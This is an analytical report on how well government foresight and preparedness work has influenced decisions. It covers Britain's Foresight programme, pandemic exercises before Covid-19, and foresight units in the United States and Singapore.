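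It is less clear whether the project made Britain better prepared for floods. One interviewee reported "next to no impact at grassroots level", where local bodies had flood defence duties but too little money and expertise. After widespread floods in 2007, an official review cited Foresight eight times in its interim report. The citations show that the project was still well known, but not that it had reduced the damage.

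### The spectrum project and new technology

In April 2004, the same month as Future Flooding, Foresight published the results of a project to find opportunities for innovation in using the electromagnetic spectrum, which includes radio waves and light. Cassingena Harper notes that it was the only project in the 2006 evaluation that dealt directly with innovation, and that it had limited impact, mainly on the trade department's technology funding programme.

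Dunleavy and colleagues found even less, and the project came last across their measures of impact. They report that the Ministry of Defence "may have" used it in work on remote sensing, that it influenced debate at Ofcom, the communications regulator, and that it encouraged an engineering body to study wireless technology. None of these is a documented change in a decision. Web searches would miss any secret military use, so "low or uncertain" is a fair rating. One interviewee said that most of the follow-up had "fallen between the boards" because no department took charge of it.

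Future Flooding had advantages that the spectrum project seems to have lacked. Defra and the Environment Agency were already responsible for floods and had budgets. A recent disaster had made the problem urgent, and a close group of researchers was already working on it. The report reached officials as they were preparing a strategy. A project on a new technology may have none of these advantages, especially if no department is yet responsible for the technology.

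The other projects suggest that this is a general problem. Neither of the two highest-rated projects was mainly about new technology. Dunleavy and colleagues struggled to find specific, major effects in government from the projects on cognitive systems, brain science, cyber trust and the spectrum, all of which dealt with advances in science or technology. "We beetle away," said a researcher on Cognitive Systems. "The corridors of power are far away." Infectious Diseases, which examined new ways to detect disease, is a partial exception, but it also followed a major foot-and-mouth outbreak and had interested officials at Defra. The floods and obesity projects are therefore weak evidence that the same method would prepare ministries for disruptive technology.

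### The Day review and the 2014 inquiry

By 2012 Sir Jeremy Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service's central office, was worried that departments were planning for the long term separately. He asked Jon Day, who chaired the committee that assesses intelligence for ministers, to review horizon scanning across government, so the review was much broader than an evaluation of Foresight.

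In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013), Day told MPs that teams often chose their own topics, wrote for no particular customer and produced work that potential users could not understand. They then threw it "over the wall into the policy area", with no arrangements for following it up. He had expected a shortage of trained people but did not find one. Most of the government did not know that the Ministry of Defence published a high-quality study of global trends. A senior academic had told Day that the government had tried to revive such work nine or ten times since the 1950s and had failed every time.

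Day's account fits what Dunleavy and colleagues had heard about handovers five years earlier, though he had some reason to be hard on previous attempts because he was now leading the tenth or eleventh. The government put the new programme under a group of permanent secretaries, the most senior officials in each department, with working groups drawn from across government. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), Heywood said that if the programme had changed nothing after a couple of years, "we will quietly pack up and move on". Oliver Letwin, the minister responsible, admitted that most of his cabinet colleagues knew about the programme but were not yet paying it much attention.

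The committee published its own report in May 2014. The MPs found "substantial weaknesses" in the new programme, according to UK Parliament's summary, *Flawed 'horizon scanning' programme an 'echo chamber' for Government views* (2014). Ministers had provided too little oversight, the new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants, and the programme had no web page of its own. The foresight consultancy School of International Futures similarly argued in *Will the UK Government's new Horizon Scanning programme work?* that departments were writing the papers themselves and so would probably repeat what they already thought.

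The MPs were much kinder to Foresight. They called its work excellent and blamed its "relative lack of impact on policy" on the Government Office for Science being in the business department rather than the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. This explanation is not very convincing. Future Flooding changed policy while Foresight was in the trade department, and the spectrum project came from the same department in the same month. The new programme was in the Cabinet Office, and the MPs still called it an echo chamber. A central location might help a team reach ministers, but it can't explain why some of Foresight's projects did so much better than others.

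In its reply, published in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014), the government saw no compelling reason to move the office, but it had merged the office's horizon scanning team with the Cabinet Office's that March. It also listed the programme's first-year achievements. Officials had ordered more work on big data, formed a group of directors to act on recommendations about scarce resources, and begun to agree on common population figures. These results were thin by Heywood's test. The reply named no policy that had changed, although the directors' group may have changed one later. That November, the committee's chair, Andrew Miller, said the reply showed "serious weakness", according to Research Professional News.

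Some of Day's lessons have since become criteria for choosing Foresight projects. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Sensemaking*, an international comparison of governments whose British entry dates from about 2024, reports that the chief scientific adviser now chooses projects partly by whether they have a clear customer in government, are timely and could inform significant, identifiable policy outcomes. It also concludes that Britain has plenty of foresight but still struggles to connect it to routine decisions. This is an expert judgement rather than a formal evaluation, since it doesn't follow any project through to a decision. In 2021, 27 years after the British programme began, *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world*, a study for the Government Office for Science, acknowledged a "limited evidence base" on what foresight achieves.

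### Programmes in other countries

Few other national technology foresight programmes have had even this much scrutiny. Cassingena Harper looked for evaluations around the world and found few, and those were limited in scope. Some used international panels and interviews, but others were light reviews by the organisers. The evaluations tended to record quick, visible effects such as new contacts, and seldom established whether a country became more innovative.

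Japan has the longest record, having run Delphi surveys since 1971. In these surveys, experts answer questions about future technologies over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others think. By 2011, 60 to 70 per cent of the topics had come about "in one way or the other", a phrase that leaves room for generous scoring. Some forecasts may also have come true because the government funded the research. Forecasts about health and the environment did well, while those about transport and energy did badly. The agency that runs the surveys says that they influenced three national science plans, but it is judging its own work. Cassingena Harper also reports a concern that the surveys are too narrow to anticipate disruptive events.

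In 2001 South Korea passed a law requiring regular technology foresight and the use of its results in science policy. The law addresses the handover problem, but a department can comply with it and still choose the wrong technologies. In China, more than 1,000 scientists took part in strategic studies that began in 2003. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reports that policymakers, including the national legislature, use its foresight work as a reference, though they could do so without changing their plans.

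Cassingena Harper concludes that evaluations give "some endorsement" to foresight as a way to set priorities, build a shared vision, make decisions more robust and make consensus more likely. Most of these benefits come before any money is allocated. They are useful when rival departments need to cooperate, but consensus is a doubtful benefit when a technology is about to overturn widely held beliefs.

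### The case for slow and indirect influence

Many practitioners think that evaluations like these measure the wrong thing. They argue that foresight works by changing how people think and whom they know, and that its effects appear years later, mixed with those of many other influences. *Evaluation of national foresight activities* (2006), which examines programmes in Britain, Germany and Hungary, concludes that no single method of evaluation suits them all and that foresight "cannot be fully evaluated independently from its context". Sir Mark Walport, the chief scientific adviser in 2013, told MPs that much of his horizon scanning team's work was meant to stimulate work by others. As evidence, he said that the team had trained more than 100 officials in about 18 months and that over 530 people had used its toolkit, but these figures do not show whether the team influenced their work.

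Good foresight may also be hard to trace because officials adopt its ideas as their own. The Future Flooding team deliberately made no recommendations to Defra. One interviewee thought it "probably a good thing that Defra thought they were coming up with ideas themselves". If foresight influences policy in this way, evaluators who search for citations will underestimate its effect.

The handheld disease detector is the best evidence for the indirect route. During the Infectious Diseases project, government plant scientists met specialists in animal and human disease. This led to a plan for a chip carrying about 30,000 known DNA patterns, which inspectors could use to identify plant and animal diseases in the field. A senior government scientist said the team would not have thought of it without "hanging out with animal and human health guys". This is only one person's recollection, but it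 includes a specific decision, a sum of money and a meeting of people who had previously worked apart. In 2008 the device was still in development, so its value was unknown.

The claim that projects take a long time to have influence has less support. If they just needed more time, older projects should generally have been doing better than newer ones when Dunleavy and colleagues compared them. But the obesity report was already among the most cited when it was only a few months old, while interest in Intelligent Infrastructure faded soon after its launch. One local official called it "a bit of a five minute wonder". Most of the influential projects seem to have had an effect early. However, a gap of six years or less may be too short to settle the question, and the scenarios that NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected in 2006 show that rejected ideas can return.

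Defenders of the slow route could support it with better records. Before a project starts, each department could write down what it plans to do and spend on the topic. Evaluators could return after five and ten years, trace ideas through dated drafts, and interview officials who had no part in the project. They could also compare the topics that the chief scientific adviser chose with those turned down. That comparison would favour the chosen topics, because a department already wanted the work. Drawing lots between equally promising topics would remove this bias at almost no cost.

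## Pandemic exercises before Covid-19

Evaluators could rarely check Britain's Foresight projects against events, because the projects concerned the distant future. Pandemic exercises can be checked sooner, although a pandemic is not a technology. The British government rehearsed two outbreaks in 2016, the American government rehearsed one in 2019, and both recorded what needed fixing. Covid-19 arrived within four years of the British exercises and within months of the American one, so we can ask how much each government had fixed by then.

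### The three exercises

The fullest account of the British exercises comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which had legal powers to obtain documents and question witnesses. The *Module 1 report* by its chair, Hallett (2024), examined what officials learned from each exercise and what they did next.

Exercise Alice was a one-day tabletop exercise in February 2016 about MERS, a coronavirus disease that has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. England's chief medical officer, Davies (2016), told participants that she had commissioned it because of a recent outbreak in South Korea. In the scenario described by Public Health England (2023), patients arrived at busy London hospitals with what looked like flu, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Health officials discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced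 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary self-isolation.

Exercise Cygnus, that October, was far larger. Over three days, more than 950 people acted out the response to a flu pandemic, with four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. They came from 13 departments, the health services, six prisons and eight of the 42 local forums that plan for emergencies. The scenario opened in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and judged Britain's plans and capabilities "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. For example, hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but social care would have needed a great deal of support to take them.

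The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion in August 2019. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists caught a new bird flu in China and carried it home. The exercise began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part over four days, and officials worked from more than 35 real operations centres.

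HHS was supposed to lead the response, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and too little money to pay them. Some participants were unsure whether HHS or FEMA, the federal disaster agency, was in charge. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies, but extra money from Congress could take two months or more to arrive.

### What governments had fixed by 2020

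An official progress table from June 2020 listed 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons as incomplete, according to Hallett. Officials had therefore finished at most eight, or 36 per cent, before the pandemic. Scotland tracked its progress separately and had finished 14 of the 22 when the pandemic began.

The British total probably overstates the government's progress, because it counts every task equally, and drafting an emergency bill is much easier than finding staff for care homes in a crisis. Officials had drafted the bill and completed some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, or updated the national flu strategy, which dated from 2011.

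Nobody took charge of the 12 actions from Alice. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the Inquiry that the department had pursued some of them "partially". It never completed the plan for quarantine or the briefing paper on South Korea. One official could presumably have written the briefing paper in a few weeks. When later asked whether each action had been completed, UKHSA, the agency that took over much of Public Health England's work, replied that it held only part of the information (UKHSA, 2023).

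A similar count for Crimson Contagion would be unfair, because HHS issued its report in January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons, but it had only about five months to act on them.

Many of the problems were much older. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had urged HHS and the Department of Homeland Security to train and hold exercises together. By January 2022, HHS had implemented 33 of the 115 recommendations that the GAO had made since 2007 about its leadership in health emergencies, according to the Sun Journal. CIDRAP's *New report notes lack of progress toward HHS emergency-preparedness goals* later put the total at 64 of 155. These recommendations cover far more than pandemic exercises, and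 HHS may have implemented some after 2020, so the counts show only that HHS was generally slow to act on advice.

The weaknesses HHS recorded in August 2019 reappeared within months. The table compares them with events described by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). The staff were investigating a Republican administration, but the dates they give are easy to check.

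| Weakness in the exercise | What happened in early 2020 |
|---|---|
| Confusion over whether HHS or FEMA was in charge | The president put FEMA in charge on 18 March, contrary to existing plans |
| Too little emergency money | HHS's two emergency funds were nearly empty in January; the White House asked Congress for more on 24 February |
| Delays in buying would let other countries take scarce supplies | The government signed its first large contracts for protective equipment on 21 March, and deliveries began in May |
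| Doubt about whether disaster law covered a pandemic | The president declared a nationwide emergency under that law on 13 March |

Crimson Contagion therefore succeeded at the first two of the five steps from noticing to benefiting. HHS identified the right problems and explained them well, but too late for anyone to fix them. HHS may still struggle with the later steps. CIDRAP's *GAO report*, on the response to mpox, says that HHS still had no department-wide programme for acting on lessons from past emergencies.

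### Why Britain did not act

In February 2017 a ministerial committee discussed pandemic flu and agreed that the government should consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, and that officials should look at "more radical" ways to control transmission. The next month officials set up a board to carry out the work, but the board left both ideas out of its plan. The ministerial committee never met again. The board missed its deadline of early 2018 and held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019.

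Officials had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hallett accepts that this delayed the work but says it would have been late anyway. The health department had also suspended its study of quarantine in East Asia while it reviewed its workload.

She gives three other reasons. Officials produced plans and guidance instead of solving the problems, experienced staff moved on, and few outsiders knew what the exercises had found. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn of Alice until the autumn of 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the discussion of quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

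Former ministers defended the switch to Yellowhammer. Oliver Dowden, who had been a Cabinet Office minister, said it had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. It had also built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. These preparations for a different emergency gave Britain real advantages, but extra staff could not replace a large contact-tracing system, which the government had to build from scratch.

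Two of the Inquiry's expert witnesses offered a better defence. They argued that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agrees. Their argument excuses the lack of a finished system for testing millions of people, but it does not excuse the failure to write a paper on South Korea.

### What the exercises left out

Britain could have acted on every lesson from Cygnus and still been badly prepared for Covid-19. The 2011 strategy assumed that a new flu virus would spread whatever the government did. In its worst case, half of the population would have symptoms and 2.5 per cent of those would die, or 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. The plan was mainly to cope with those deaths. Because Cygnus began in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic, participants had no chance to practise stopping the virus early.

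Exercise Alice involved a coronavirus and raised the question of quarantine, but its scenario stopped at 50 cases. Exercise Cygnus simulated a full pandemic, but participants treated the spread of the virus as a given. According to Hallett, nobody at the health department or Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how to stop a new disease from becoming a pandemic in Britain. No British exercise before 2020 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. When Covid-19 arrived, the government in effect abandoned the 2011 strategy.

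Hallett concludes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its past exercises. This conclusion is more convincing for the coronavirus exercises than for Cygnus. A 2003 exercise in Northern Ireland about SARS, another coronavirus disease, recommended contact tracing that officials could expand. The health department said in September 2020 that it might have started building testing systems sooner if it had understood the response in Asia more fully. Neither Hallett nor the department estimates how many deaths better preparation would have prevented.

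### Where preparation seems to have helped

Britain did become better at handling small outbreaks. In March 2015, NHS England tested how four hospitals would cope with Ebola, and found them confident about treating one patient but much less confident about treating several. Soon afterwards it created a programme for dangerous infections, which later opened four two-bed centres for airborne diseases. UKHSA's *Disease detectives* (2019) describes how one of these centres, in Liverpool, treated a MERS patient while a team traced the patient's contacts. In this case, preparation led to money, beds and a working response. The exercise may have played only a small part, because the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had already alarmed the government.

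South Korea and Taiwan prepared on a much larger scale. After MERS, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It was detecting Covid-19 cases and isolating people in January 2020. Taiwan, which had experienced SARS, also expanded testing quickly, quarantined contacts and restricted travel early. Hallett takes this account from a statement by Jeremy Hunt, who was Britain's health secretary during Alice and Cygnus, not from a study of the two countries. The account doesn't separate the effect of their preparations from other causes, such as how willing people were to follow the rules.

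Both countries had also experienced a real outbreak, which probably makes it easier to persuade a finance ministry to pay for empty beds. Britain had one confirmed SARS infection and no deaths. Its officials drew similar lessons about contact tracing and quarantine from their exercises and from other countries, but did not build the capacity. Hallett thinks that Britain's experience of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 also gave its governments a false sense of security.

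### Did better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

The Global Health Security Index scores countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. In 2019 it ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both later had very high numbers of deaths. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) compared OECD members, most of them rich countries, and found that the index did not predict how well they coped. In *Rethinking pandemic preparation*, Aitken, Chin and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores tended to report more cases and deaths.

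These early results are misleading because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and count their dead more thoroughly. Suppose everyone catches a disease that kills 5 per cent of people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. A country with 20 per cent of its people over 65 would have 10,800 deaths per million, and one with 4 per cent would have 2,960. If good preparation prevented a third of the deaths in the older country, it would still have 7,200 per million. If the younger country recorded only a quarter of its deaths, its official figure would be 740, and the better-prepared country would appear to have done almost ten times worse.

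Later studies that adjusted for age disagree. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), published in the Lancet, covered 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) to avoid relying on poor records. After adjusting for age and income, they found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. But the link did not appear when they used other estimates of excess deaths. Some members of the team had also worked on the index.

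Together, the studies give no good reason to think preparedness was harmful, and only weak evidence that the index measured something useful. The index mostly covers whether a country has laboratories, plans and laws, not whether its leaders will use them in time. Britain's high score also partly reflected its readiness to carry out a strategy it soon dropped.

### What carries over to a disruptive technology

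These failures to follow through could happen after any exercise, including one about AI. Hallett recommends that governments publish each exercise's findings within three months and, within six months, a plan that states who will do what. That schedule would have exposed the problem with Alice by August 2016. Organisers of technology exercises could also avoid a gap like the one between Alice and Cygnus by varying the type and scale of the threat separately, and by starting at least one scenario early enough for participants to prevent the crisis.

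Other lessons transfer less well. Pandemics have happened many times, and measures such as testing, isolation and protective equipment work against many diseases, so a government can pay for them before it knows which virus is coming. It may have no similarly general measures for a new technology. Britain's health department was also clearly responsible for pandemics, but a new technology may have no department in charge of it, as Foresight's spectrum project found.

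The aims also differ. Almost everyone wants to stop a deadly virus, but customers and investors want a disruptive technology to spread, and slowing it could deprive the public of something valuable. A ministry rehearsing its response to such a technology would first have to decide what it was trying to prevent.

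## Foresight units in the United States and Singapore

After Britain's pandemic exercises, many of the officials who should have acted on the lessons moved to other work. A permanent foresight unit ought to follow up better, because its staff are still there the next year. It can also study a new technology before any department is responsible for it. But it can do these things only while it has funding. The US government has closed three well-known units, two of them in 2025, and has since revived one in a smaller form. Singapore has kept and enlarged a system that began in its defence ministry in the late 1980s. The survival of Singapore's system does not show that its foresight was more useful, because a government can keep or close a unit regardless of its usefulness.

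| American unit | Customer | Main product | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), 1972–1995 | Committees of Congress | Long public studies of a technology, with policy options | Congress stopped funding it |
| Strategic Futures Group | The president and senior security officials | *Global Trends*, a public report every four years | The intelligence director cut it in August 2025 |
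| Office of Net Assessment, from 1973 | The defence secretary and deputy secretary | Mostly secret comparisons of American and rival military power | The defence secretary closed it in March 2025 and restored a smaller version in October |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created OTA because it did not want to depend on the president's officials for advice about technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw its work. OTA's staff described the options and their likely consequences, and left the choice to members of Congress.

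OTA's influence is easiest to trace in the law on lie detectors. In 1983 it reviewed the research and found little evidence that the tests worked for screening job applicants. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them that way, and supporters of the ban had drawn on the review. This public record is better evidence than an official's memory, but trade unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned against the tests for years, so Congress might have passed the ban anyway. Lie detectors were also decades old by then, so the review assessed an existing technology and was hardly foresight.

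OTA's defenders also claim that its study of the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers saved $368 million, enough to fund OTA for about 17 years at its final budget of roughly $22 million a year. The figure is right only if the Social Security Administration would otherwise have spent the money, and it comes from people who were trying to keep OTA open.

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending first. They called OTA wasteful and said other bodies could do its work. Some also thought it was hostile to their party. In 1984 it had published a paper that was very sceptical of the near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles that President Reagan hoped to build. OTA's defenders replied that both parties had supervised its work, and Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led an attempt to save it.

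The complaint that OTA was slow is more relevant to its usefulness. Its major studies often took more than a year, while a committee may have only weeks to decide how to vote. Only the 12 members of Congress on OTA's board, out of 535, had a direct part in running it, so most members had little reason to defend it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has taken over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). GAO did its first technology assessment in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team writes long assessments, which are slow to produce, and two-page briefings, which partly solve that problem. GAO is much harder to close than OTA was, because Congress needs its audits. The law that created OTA is still in force, but attempts to restore its funding have failed.

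### *Global Trends* and the charge of partisanship

The Strategic Futures Group was the long-range foresight unit of the National Intelligence Council, which brings together the views of the American intelligence agencies. Its main task was to write *Global Trends*, which described how the world might change over the next 15 or 20 years.

Some of its warnings were good. The 2008 edition described a possible pandemic of a new respiratory disease before 2025, perhaps starting in China. The 2017 edition included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced travel. Neither warning is known to have changed a budget, and the United States was short of protective equipment when Covid-19 arrived. SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, an article from an American news site, credits the reports with informing planning for decades but names no plan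 that changed. Of the three American units, this one has the weakest evidence of having influenced a particular decision.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, eliminated the group and cancelled the 2025 edition. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation claimed that the group had neglected its purpose and that a "deep state" within the intelligence agencies had used it to push a partisan agenda. Her team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

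American intelligence standards require analysts to explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and stay independent of politics, so a serious breach would be a good reason to withdraw a report. But the fact sheet does not quote the draft or identify which standard the draft broke. The complaint about the president's priorities is not evidence of bias, since a study of the next 20 years that supported all of them would be more suspicious than one that did not.

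Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on its staff "offensive and wrong". Former officials told the New York Times that its treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels. Sullivan is not neutral, since analysts did much of the work on the draft while he was in office. However, the 2021 edition also treated climate change as a major force, and analysts had prepared most of it during Trump's first term, so the subject alone is poor evidence of partisanship. Outsiders could judge the rest of the charge if the government released the draft and its review of it.

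Saving money doesn't seem to have been the main reason. ODNI estimated that shrinking or merging three other centres and the intelligence university would save a total of about $86 million a year, but it gave no figure for the Strategic Futures Group. It also named bodies that already did, or would take over, the work of those four organisations, but it named no successor for the long-range work. In the same reorganisation, Gabbard told the agencies' research arm to work on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant".

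*Global Trends* was unusually vulnerable to a change of president. Intelligence staff did most of the work during one presidential term and, according to SAN, usually published the report in the first months of the next administration. A new president could therefore receive a long-range view of the world developed under a defeated rival. Publishing mid-term would avoid this, but the report would then come too late to influence a new team before it had settled its plans.

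Rebuilding the group would now be difficult. By June 2026 the intelligence director's office had an acting head, who had removed about 50 more staff in less than a week (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*).

### The Office of Net Assessment

Andrew Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment for its first 41 years. He compared the United States with a rival over a long period and looked for lasting advantages that each could exploit. An essay by one of his former staff, in a version published by the Washington research institute CNAS (2025), describes an office with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million.

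In *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, that former staff member, Krepinevich, partly credits one of the office's studies for the revival of the B-1 bomber in 1981. The reasoning was that the Soviet Union had very long borders to defend, so if the United States kept building bombers, Soviet leaders would spend more on air defences and have less left for weapons of attack. The argument was original and led to a specific prediction about Soviet spending. But Reagan had already attacked President Carter for cancelling the B-1, so he would probably have revived it without the study.

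Small Wars Journal (2025) repeats a claim that the office was also behind Air-Sea Battle, a concept for how the American navy and air force could fight together against an enemy with long-range missiles. A military concept is a more direct product of the office's work than a bomber, but it remains an idea until it changes what the forces buy or practise.

The office's more recent work shows that a good forecast may not change decisions. A 2016 study predicted that robotics and AI would make warfare cheaper and faster, and reduce the advantage of expensive equipment such as $90 million jets. Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) points to Ukraine, which has used drones to destroy costly Russian ships and air defences. That supports the forecast, but the Pentagon went on buying the jets. Defense One also credits the office's earlier work on information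 technology with prompting a rethink of how the forces were organised, but gives no date or budget. James Baker ran the office from 2015, and his Council on Foreign Relations biography, *Jim Baker*, similarly says that his assessments "informed decisions" by the defence secretary and others.

Secrecy makes all these claims hard to check and may also hide successes the office had. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report carried in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, calls the office "often secretive and sometimes opaque" and notes that some of its work had no tangible result.

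### Why the Pentagon closed the office and then restored it

On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the staff of the Office of Net Assessment to move to other jobs and cancelled its contracts. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), he also asked for a plan to rebuild it within 30 days. A spokesman described the closure as one of several cuts to research with no immediate use for weapons, which is a strange criticism of an office whose job was to look decades ahead. The spokesman also said the closure would help the Pentagon deal with "pressing national security challenges".

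Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had complained about waste for years. *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (Lubin, 2025) reports his claim that closing the office would save $20 million. That is about 0.002 per cent of a defence budget of roughly $850 billion. He also objected to payments of more than $1 million between 2012 and 2017 to an academic who had been an informant in the FBI's investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign. *Trump Shuts Down Pentagon Office Linked to Russiagate Probe*, published by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, presents the office's link to that investigation as important background to the closure.

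Opponents of the closure also think the payments mattered, but consider them a bad reason to close the office. Analysts at RSIS (2025), an international affairs school in Singapore, concluded that the motive was at least partly political. They note that the day after Hegseth's order, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Others criticised the quality of the office's work. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports a charge that the office had "lost its way in the past decade or more", roughly the period since Marshall retired.

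Hostility to the office has also come from a Democratic administration. In 2011 Robert Gates, President Obama's defence secretary, proposed cutting its research budget. Chuck Hagel, a later Obama defence secretary, reportedly wanted to reduce its funding and move it down the Pentagon hierarchy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the office in *Obama defunding the Pentagon's net assessment brains*, and a group of congressmen led by a Republican also defended it.

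In October 2025, about seven months after closing the office, the Pentagon reinstated a smaller version. The old director was a principal adviser to the defence secretary. In June 2026, the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's official list, *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), still recorded the director's post as abolished and named no new holder. The list is not meant to be complete, but the omission suggests that the new office ranks lower, a demotion Marshall's supporters had feared under Hagel.

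The budget also suggests that the Pentagon never meant to end the work. On 30 June 2025, while the office was closed, the government asked Congress for about $3.5 million for one of the office's research accounts in 2026, according to HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*. Congress had approved $2.9 million for 2025, and someone may simply have carried the line forward. Together with Hegseth's request for a rebuilding plan, the budget request makes the closure look more like a way to replace the staff and the agenda than a judgement that long-range analysis was useless. The office still lost experience when Baker left government. In 2026 he joined the AI company Anthropic, where he studies how AI affects American institutions and competition with China.

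### How Singapore's system works

Singapore's defence ministry began trying out scenarios in the late 1980s, using methods developed at Shell. In 1995 the government set up a Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister, so that scenarios could also cover the economy and society. The office wrote a set of national scenarios every few years.

The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme followed in 2004, after the discovery in 2001 of a plan to bomb foreign embassies and the SARS outbreak of 2003 had surprised the government. The programme gave agencies shared software for searching large numbers of documents for weak signals, so that a clue held by one agency could reach another. It was part of the national security secretariat, which also reported to the prime minister's office.

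In 2009 Singapore's government added the Centre for Strategic Futures, a small team that looks for problems no ministry is watching and trains officials in foresight. Since 2015 the centre has been part of the Strategy Group, which coordinates plans across ministries from within the prime minister's office.

Officials in Singapore describe the national scenarios as an input to ministries' strategies and budgets. Foresight staff there work beside the staff who coordinate the plans, which should ease the handover problem that Dunleavy and colleagues found in Britain. But a ministry can easily mention a scenario in a plan it had already chosen, and the government publishes too little about ministries' budget requests to show whether the scenarios changed them.

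The best-known decision credited to Singapore's scenarios is the launch in 1997 of Singapore 21, a public consultation on what would make citizens feel they belonged. Officials link it to that year's national scenarios. In one of these, "Hotel Singapore", people treated the country as a convenient place to stay and felt little loyalty to it. The timing fits, but Singapore's leaders had worried about emigration and identity since independence, and a consultation is a modest result compared with a change in spending or law. Agencies have used the risk-scanning programme to study subjects such as infectious disease, but it is harder to find a decision that its warnings changed.

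### Has anyone tested Singapore's reputation?

Singapore's reputation rests mainly on the accounts of its own officials. The most influential of them is probably Peter Ho, who ran the defence ministry and then the civil service, helped to create the risk-scanning programme and the Centre for Strategic Futures, and later became the centre's senior adviser. His lectures are often candid about the limits of prediction, but he is describing a system he helped to build, as Wack was when he wrote about Shell. Foreign studies, including the 2021 study for Britain's Government Office for Science, mostly describe how the system is organised.

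Two episodes provide a rough external check. The first is Covid-19, which killed 29 people in Singapore in 2020, a very low number for a country of more than five million. After SARS, the government had invested in contact tracing and built a 330-bed centre for infectious diseases, which opened shortly before the pandemic. These investments are good evidence of preparedness, but SARS is enough to explain them, as it is in Taiwan. Covid-19 also spread widely through crowded dormitories for migrant workers, which accounted for most of the country's cases that year. The government's main published review of its response, in 2023, was again a self-assessment.

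The second episode reflects less well on Singapore's foresight system. In the 2000s the population grew quickly, and the supply of public housing and trains did not keep up. The ruling party's share of the vote fell to about 60 per cent in 2011, its lowest since independence. Lee Hsien Loong, the prime minister, later admitted that the government had lacked "20/20 foresight". The need for more homes and trains was far easier to foresee than a new technology, and by then the scenario office had existed for more than a decade. The office may have missed the problem, or ministers may have ignored its warnings. Either way, a respected foresight system close to the prime minister did not prevent the shortages.

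### How far one-party rule explains it

The People's Action Party has won every general election in Singapore since 1959, so the country's foresight units have always worked under the party that set them up. The party can also expect to be in office when long-term investments produce results, which gives ministers more reason to listen to the units. But officials may find it harder to write frank scenarios in which the ruling party is the problem.

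The American units repeatedly had to win over new governments. The Office of Net Assessment survived seven changes of party in the White House before Hegseth closed it 52 days after the eighth. *Global Trends* survived four and ended after the fifth. OTA was more sheltered, a little like Singapore's units, because Democrats held the House of Representatives from its founding until January 1995, although Republicans controlled the Senate for six of those years. OTA closed that September, after its first change of party in the House.

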